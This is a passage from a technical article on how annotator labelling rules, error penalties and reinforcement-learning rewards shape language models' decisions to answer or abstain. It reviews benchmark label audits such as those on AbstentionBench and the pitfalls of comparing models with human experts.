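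| **Experts who accept likely inferences** | Warranted answer (1) | Needless abstention (0) |
| **Experts who require proof** | Premature conclusion (0) | Correct abstention (1) |
| **Dawid-Skene label** | Warranted answer (1) | Needless abstention (0) |
| **Dawid-Skene posterior** | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| **Vote share** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The vote share suits the umbrella sentence because all five annotators read it in full. The posterior of 0.86 would be more appropriate for a forty-page lease in which three people had overlooked the clause on pets.

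A builder whose test contains both kinds of item therefore has reason to treat them differently, even when the votes are the same. She could use a low threshold for long documents and vote shares for short passages, as long as she decides this before seeing any model's scores.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

All of these scores treat a premature conclusion and a needless abstention as equally bad. If a premature conclusion costs k times as much as a needless abstention, and p is the probability that an answer is warranted, the cut-off worked out for soft labels means that the model should answer when

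p > k / (1 + k).

The cut-off is 0.75 with k = 3 and 0.9 with k = 9.

Changing the penalties for errors can change which model is best even when the labels stay the same. Under the experts' labels, E's 20 premature conclusions carry a total penalty of 20k, M's mistakes 7 + 2k, and C's needless abstentions 15. E has the lowest total if k is below about 0.39, C if k is above 4, and M in between. A shop that would rather risk a wrong answer than annoy its customers might set k at 0.25, which gives totals of 5 for E, 7.5 for M and 15 for C. A hospital might set k at 5, which gives 100, 17 and 15.

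The hospital would reach a different decision with the two-of-five labels. E's mistakes would carry a total penalty of 10k, M's 15 and C's 25. E has the lowest total up to k = 1.5, and M has the lowest after that. C is never the best choice, however harmful a premature conclusion is, because under these labels M makes no premature conclusions. If the experts are right, M makes two, but the labels count them as warranted answers, so raising the penalty for premature conclusions doesn't affect M's total.

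The formula can also be used to find the k implied by a voting rule. A developer who maximises accuracy under the two-of-five rule should answer when more than 31.4% of annotators would find the item answerable. If p is that share, the cut-off implies k = 0.314/0.686, or about 0.46, so she is acting as if a premature conclusion were less than half as bad as a needless abstention. The six-of-ten rule used for VizWiz has a cut-off of about 0.55, which implies a k of about 1.2.

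The builder may not have intended these implied penalties. She may lower the threshold to correct for annotators who overlook answers, without judging either mistake to be worse. If she lowers it because she dislikes needless abstentions, and then also penalizes them more heavily in the score, she counts the same preference twice. It is cleaner to choose the labels that best reflect whether the text is sufficient and put the penalties in the scoring formula, where readers can see and change them.

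### Telling the model the penalty

A model can't adjust to a cost it doesn't know about. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding the scoring rule to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

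If the model makes no reading errors, this penalty equals k. Abstaining on an answerable item scores 1 point less than answering it, and answering an unanswerable item scores t/(1 − t) points less than abstaining. Setting k to t/(1 − t) makes the cut-off k/(1 + k) equal to t.

Real models make reading errors, and the penalty applies to those too. If there is a 60% chance that the shop's policy is sufficient, and the model reads sufficient policies correctly 90% of the time, its chance of answering correctly is 54%. It should answer the blender question when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.75.

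A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows that a penalty of L for mistakes creates the same incentives as no penalty and a reward of L/(1 + L) for "I don't know". With L = 3, the reward is 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should guess only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 under stated scoring rules, using 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA. The questions come without a source text, so the models had to judge whether they could answer from memory, not whether a document was sufficient. They abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining.

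The experiment also shows that the scoring rule can reverse a comparison between real systems. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. Without a stated rule, this check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the researchers rescored the same responses with a 1-point penalty for each mistake, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

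Other evidence suggests that models respond much less to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025) gave 11 models school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, though they got more than 10% of their answers wrong. Part of the difference could be that SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and a model may recognise an unfamiliar name more easily than a slip in its own reasoning. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

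Even when the instructions state a penalty for mistakes, someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake on contested items. Suppose the instructions set t at 0.9, and a model answers "Yes" because it is 95% sure that Priya's umbrella means rain. A scorer whose guidelines forbid likely inferences then deducts 9 points, although the model followed its instructions and may be right about the weather. The builder needs to tell the model which standard of proof applies as well as how confident it must be to answer.

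### Labels as training rewards

Scoring rules affect how models behave as well as how they rank, because developers train models to score well. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a question, a program assigns each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, a model that maximises its reward will answer when its probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input.

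Developers sometimes choose a cut-off without noticing. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer sets it at 0.5. The paper proposes a reward for abstaining that is positive when the model usually fails at a question and negative when it usually succeeds. This reward is still zero when the model succeeds half of the time, so it strengthens the incentive on each side of the cut-off without moving it.

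The best evidence that models learn the cut-off in their reward comes from experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues. They trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles, changing little except λ, the penalty for a mistake, and then scored every copy under every penalty. Each copy did best at or near the penalty it was trained with. The copy trained with λ = 0 scored 0.84 when mistakes had no penalty and −2.36 when each mistake lost 20 points. The copy trained with λ = 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty, mostly by abstaining on hard puzzles. Training with λ = 20 went too far and produced a model that abstained on every puzzle.

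The pattern was less consistent on competition maths problems, where the copy trained with a given penalty scored best under that penalty in three cases out of five. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

A shop and a hospital could share a single model if it adjusted to the stated penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to a step in a popular training algorithm. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question, then divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. The division removes most of the information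 about how serious a mistake is. If half of the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, for example, the wrong ones get −1 and the abstentions +1 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9.

He and colleagues dropped the division and shrank the rewards at high confidence targets, where the penalties would otherwise be large enough to disrupt training. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the instructions, but 81% is well short of the 90% the user asked for.

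Training can also produce behaviour that doesn't match the cut-off, because a model improves as it learns. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied training that gives a fixed reward for a safe response and a larger one for a successful attempt. In one set of runs, the safe response was "I don't know" and the attempts were answers to school maths problems. They predicted that a model would keep attempting problems if its success rate before training, multiplied by the reward for success, exceeded the reward for the safe response. No run that met this condition ended with the model giving up on attempts. In some other tasks, models that fell slightly short of it also kept making attempts, because those attempts improved quickly enough to become worthwhile.

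In these experiments, the reward depended on whether an answer was right, whereas *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses answerability labels directly, with separate rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. When needless abstentions carried no penalty, the model became much more cautious. It was best at refusing unanswerable questions in this setting, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. Adding a penalty restored much of that accuracy, and a penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5.

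The rule behind the labels also affects when a model trained on such rewards learns to answer. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a premature conclusion. Suppose also that the model reads perfectly and can estimate the share of the annotator pool that would judge an item answerable. The table gives the pool share above which the model should answer, if each item's label or vote share comes from five random annotators.

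| Penalty L | Intended cut-off | Two-of-five labels | Majority labels | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| **9** | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With two-of-five labels and a penalty of 3, the model is expected to answer some questions that most annotators consider unanswerable, although its developer meant to make it cautious. The probability of an "answerable" label can still reach 75% for these questions because the label requires only two votes. Majority labels also lower the cut-off when the penalty is above 1, because a panel of five will usually produce a majority for "answerable" when 64% of the pool supports it. With vote shares as the reward, the penalty sets the required level of support as intended, though the developer should still correct the votes first if annotators often overlook answers.

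A developer can also postpone the choice of cut-off by training the model to predict individual votes instead of a finished label. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that a model trained on single judgements, like those for the Natural Questions training items, can in principle learn how the whole pool of annotators would divide. The developer can then apply a cut-off of 0.314, 0.5 or 0.9 to the same predictions. However, they found that they could control how readily one of their own systems answered more reliably by changing the weight of "no answer" labels during training than by adjusting a cut-off afterwards. They gave these labels less weight because a "no answer" label carries less information than the location of an answer.

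## What happens to scores on real benchmarks

In the invented test of 100 items, changing the labelling rule moved one model from last place to first. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a real answerability benchmark, with one set of votes labelled under several rules and every model scored under each. The evidence on how often the rule changes a conclusion comes instead from audits of existing labels and from other tasks. One such task is choosing an automated judge, where Guerdan and colleagues found that the ranking could reverse.

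### The labels in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, combines more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Each question has a yes/no label for whether a model should abstain, but the labelling method varies widely between datasets. SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, a set of questions about computer science papers, already had labels for whether a text answers the question. For FreshQA, which covers current affairs, the researchers compared versions of the answer key from two dates and marked a question unanswerable if its answer had changed since the models' training data ended. They made other questions unanswerable by deleting information, for example by removing the figures from a school maths problem and keeping only its final question.

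The benchmark doesn't include the votes, so users can't apply a stricter or looser threshold. The researchers did leave out a modified version of Natural Questions because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries could be answered without any supplied text.

Their best-known finding is that training models to reason at length lowered abstention by an average of 24 percentage points, or about a third. They compared two ordinary models with their reasoning versions. On items labelled unanswerable, the abstention rate fell from 66% to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 71% to 43% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Both reasoning versions answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the originals did.

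### Labels that four models reject

Li, Zhou and colleagues audited these labels in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (June 2026). They ran four of their own models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 35,641 of the questions. They flagged the 3,821 questions (10.7%) where all four models made the same decision about whether to answer and that decision contradicted the label.

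The flags are concentrated in a few subsets. The six that the researchers examined most closely contain 41% of the questions but three-quarters of the flags. Four of those six are among the largest in the benchmark.

| Subset | Why an item is labelled "unanswerable" | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **MoralChoice** | The moral dilemma has no clear right choice | 32.6% |
| **MediQ** | Patient details deleted | 32.5% |
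| **Known Unknown Questions** | Source dataset says nobody knows the answer | 17.2% |
| **MMLU history** | Background text deleted | 16.7% |
| **ALCUNA** | Supplied facts about a species are too few | 15.2% |
| **SQuAD 2.0** | Question writers aimed for questions the passage can't answer | 11.1% |
| **WorldSense** | Description leaves the objects' relationship open | 1.9% |
| **GSM8K** | Figures deleted from a maths problem | 0.9% |

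Deletion worked well for the maths problems because nobody can guess the missing figures. It worked badly for MediQ, where Li and colleagues found that it keeps the first sentence about the patient. One shortened item describes a 65-year-old woman with newly diagnosed breast cancer and asks which operation removes the entire breast. The options include "mastectomy", and the answer doesn't depend on any other details about her. In the history subset, a question about what the monk Xuanzang is known for lost its background text but kept an option about retrieving Buddhist texts from India.

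MoralChoice has a different problem. In one item that Li and colleagues examined, a friend wants help unloading stolen art from a van. The instructions require the answer A or B and forbid replies such as "I cannot", but the correct response is labelled as abstaining. All four models picked the option of refusing the friend and lost credit for it. Annotators could not fix this item by voting, because the instructions contradict the label.

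Most of the published examples are questions labeled "unanswerable" that the models answer reasonably, so the benchmark wrongly counts those answers as premature conclusions. Known Unknown Questions has errors in both directions. It labels as unanswerable a question about how deep-sea technology will affect marine archaeology, which a model can usefully discuss, and it labels as answerable some factual questions that are badly underspecified.

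### Why a flag is only a reason to look

Li and colleagues treat a flag as a strong signal that an item needs checking, not as proof of a bad label. They call their four models "substantially different", but three come from the same family, and all four learned from comparisons of reasoning that a single larger model had labelled. As with the panels that Kohli studied, their four votes are probably worth far fewer than four independent votes.

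AbstentionBench exists because models tend to answer questions they shouldn't, so the audit can also flag a correct label when all four models make that mistake. MediQ is multiple-choice, so a model that always picks an option will contradict every correct "unanswerable" label in it. The audit doesn't report how many of the 3,821 flagged labels a person confirmed as wrong, so 10.7% is not an estimate of the error rate. It isn't an upper limit either, because the audit doesn't flag wrong labels that match the models' wrong answers.

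Checks of other benchmarks support using models to find suspicious items and people to judge them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that selecting images that models fail on raises the share with wrong labels. The strictest selections consisted mostly of images with wrong labels and images containing several objects, where more than one label could be right. The study also tested its annotator on 30 images whose correct labels were known. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If an auditor with those error rates rejected 20% of flagged labels, about 28% of the flagged labels would actually be wrong.

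A common automatic method for finding label errors compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on the same labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels for scanned documents, explains that this fails when errors are frequent and systematic because the model learns the errors and becomes confident in them. A model trained on MediQ's shortened questions might similarly learn to abstain on the mastectomy item, in which case the method would not flag that item's label.

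Benchmarks can also wrongly label unanswerable questions as answerable. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used language models to recalculate the answers to 1,047 medical test questions. The models reached a large majority on 887, and for 66 of those they concluded that the question had no valid answer. If the models were right, the original benchmark marked correct abstentions on those questions as wrong. The study estimates that at least 27.3% of the original labels were wrong, though this figure too rests largely on agreement among models.

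### Rescoring without the worst subsets

Li and colleagues rescored five versions of their 14-billion-parameter model after removing MoralChoice and MediQ. The F1 score for abstentions rose for all five versions, by 3 to 9 points.

Reducing the benchmark did not change the paper's main comparison. With an ordinary prompt, the version trained by the paper's new method scored 5.6 points higher than the standard version on both the full benchmark and the reduced one, where the scores were 71.6 and 66.0.

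When the researchers removed the two subsets, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of correct abstention widened from 6.6 to 7.3 points. They argue that this is evidence that bad labels had been hiding differences between training methods, but the gap would have widened even if every removed label had been right. Models seldom abstain on either subset, so removing both raises every version's rate by a similar factor. The standard version's rate rose by 13%, from 45.2% to 51.3%, and the same increase would widen a 6.6-point gap to 7.5 points. The rescoring therefore shows that the two subsets lower every version's score, but not that their labels are wrong.

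### Whether the 24-point drop survives

Bad labels could in principle have produced the drop that Kirichenko and colleagues reported. Suppose reasoning training makes a model better at identifying the mastectomy question as answerable. It will then answer the question instead of abstaining, and the benchmark will count the improvement as a failure to abstain. Comparing two models on the same labels doesn't remove this bias, because the reasoning model answers more of the mislabelled items.

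However, the two subsets with the most flags, MediQ and MoralChoice, can't explain most of the 24-point drop. If each of the 20 datasets counts equally in the average, these two could contribute at most 10 points, and only if abstention on both had fallen from 100% to zero. The leading models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested hardly ever abstained on MediQ, so abstention there had little room to fall. If neither subset showed any drop, removing them would increase the average drop from 24 points to about 27.

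The drop also appears on the maths and science questions, including the GSM8K problems, where the four models rejected fewer than 1% of labels. Reasoning can't recover a deleted figure, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models often invented one. These results are good evidence that reasoning training reduced abstention in these two models. The size of the drop is less certain because nobody has recalculated it with corrected labels.

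The scoring also adds some uncertainty. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it matched human verdicts 88% of the time. Its instructions included the item's label and a warning that the label might be unreliable. If the label still influenced the model, a wrong label could have affected both the classification of a response and whether that response earned credit.

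Later studies mostly found an effect in the same direction. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the reasoning models did worse at abstaining relative to answering. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made it abstain slightly less often on medical questions.

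The Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues shows how much the size of the effect can depend on the scoring rule. They ran 13 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. When the models couldn't search for documents, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. But in 54.6% of the lost abstentions, the model instead denied that the feature in question existed. Thakur and colleagues count these denials as failures, whereas the judge in AbstentionBench is told to accept a reply that challenges a question's premise. Under that rule, more than half of the lost abstentions would probably still count as abstentions.

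When the models could search once, reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six models from the Qwen3 family and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven models. A general claim that reasoning harms abstention is therefore too strong, at least for models that read retrieved documents.

### Rankings before and after

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) is the nearest published case to a rescored answerability benchmark. It re-examined 1,749 items used to test models that check whether a document supports a statement, and found that 117 (6.7%) had wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous items had incomplete documents, and others required knowledge that the document didn't supply, such as that H₂O is water. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the models' rankings, but the paper doesn't compare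 majority vote with other ways of settling the same votes.

Bonagiri and colleagues made that comparison on four datasets that don't test answerability. The closest to an answerability test is QAGS, in which annotators judged whether a news article supports each sentence of a summary. The table shows how many systems changed rank when the researchers replaced majority vote with posterior credit.

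| Dataset | Responses | Unanimous | Systems that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** (chatbot replies) | 960 | 16.6% | 0 of 6 |
| **QAGS** (news summaries) | 953 | 65.6% | 0 of 2 |
| **MSLR** (medical summaries) | 39 | 69.2% | 5 of 6 |
| **ConvAbuse** (abusive conversations) | 2,894 | 78.4% | 0 of 2 |

On MT-Bench, all six systems kept their ranks even though annotators were rarely unanimous and one system's score rose from 0.48 to 0.62. The rankings did change on MSLR, which has only two annotators and four to eight summaries per system. With so few summaries, a couple of contested labels can reorder systems with close scores.

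On MT-Bench, posterior credit gave modestly more stable rankings than the other two methods. When the researchers used only some of the annotators, the standard deviation of a system's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid-Skene labels and 0.20 under posterior credit. On MSLR, where the method had only two annotators to learn from, posterior credit was slightly less stable than the others, at 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for both majority vote and Dawid-Skene.

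On MT-Bench, an earlier decision about how to score ties mattered more than the choice between these rules. Annotators had compared pairs of replies and could declare a tie, so the researchers had to convert each result into a grade for a single reply. GPT-4 came first and GPT-3.5 Turbo second when a tie earned half credit, but the order reversed when a tie counted as a win. Builders of an answerability test face a similar decision when annotators call an item partially answerable.

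In the researchers' simulations, Dawid-Skene labels were the most accurate. Posterior credit beat majority vote when many annotators were unreliable, but not when each item had few votes. With three votes per item, the mean squared error of the systems' scores was 0.0036 for Dawid-Skene labels, 0.0048 for majority vote and 0.0057 for posterior credit. Partial credit probably pulls the scores of good and bad systems towards the average when there are few votes. All three rules still ranked the simulated systems with at least 96.9% accuracy in every setting.

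Large differences between systems therefore tend to survive a change of rule, while small ones may not.

### Models that seem to beat people

Contested items can also distort a comparison between models and people. Suppose a researcher selects only the items on which two annotators disagreed about answerability. The annotators therefore never agree with each other on these items. Any third label matches exactly one of theirs on each item, so even a coin toss agrees with each annotator about half the time and appears to do better than people.

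*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three software engineering benchmarks where language models had rated items such as code summaries. Earlier studies had combined several people's ratings into a median and checked how well a model agreed with it. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median content rating (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.45 in one programming language and 0.41 in another. Agreement among the human raters was close to zero, so the model seemed far better than a person.

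He and colleagues then replaced the model with a human rater. They selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed and compared this rater with those two. The rater appeared to lead by 0.48 in the first language and 0.39 in the second, while GPT-4 Turbo, scored in the same way, appeared to lead by 0.26 and 0.30. These apparent leads came from how the researchers had selected the summaries.

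Comparing a model with the median rating creates a second distortion, because the median is less noisy than any one person's rating. Six people rated 400 messages describing code changes on how well each explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with their median was 0.75, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.69, which makes the model look better than a person. But when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

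The same correction should apply to answerability. A model's agreement with a majority label is comparable to one annotator's agreement with the majority of the other annotators, not to the agreement between two annotators. The Minecraft judge's kappa with individual annotators avoids the second distortion because neither side of that comparison uses a pooled label.

Scoring clear and contested items together can also make a weak model look as good as an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using majority labels from five other radiologists. It separated the results by how many of the five had agreed. The table gives F1 scores for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

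| Radiologists who agreed on the label | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three of five** | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **Four of five** | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| **All five** | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The models slightly outscored the radiologists on the most contested images but scored far below them on the clear ones. For several findings, Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on images with a three-to-two split but worse on images with a unanimous label.

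Elangovan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a new expert's opinions follow the same distribution as the panel's, her chance of matching the majority equals the majority's share of the vote. On three-to-two items she should score about 60%, ten points above chance. The three radiologists averaged between 62% and 67% accuracy on such images for the findings the paper reports in most detail. A careful reader of the shop's returns policy would face the same limit, because two-fifths of people like her disagree with the majority label on the blender.

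They also cite work on dermatology by Stutz and colleagues, who found that ignoring uncertainty in the labels makes models' performance look better than it is. Uncertain labels can therefore inflate a model's score while lowering experts' scores.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement and giving most weight to items on which experts agree. On an answerability test, separate results would show whether a model's advantage comes from clear items or from items that split the annotators three to two. But unanimous labels can be wrong, for example when all five annotators miss the clause on pets.
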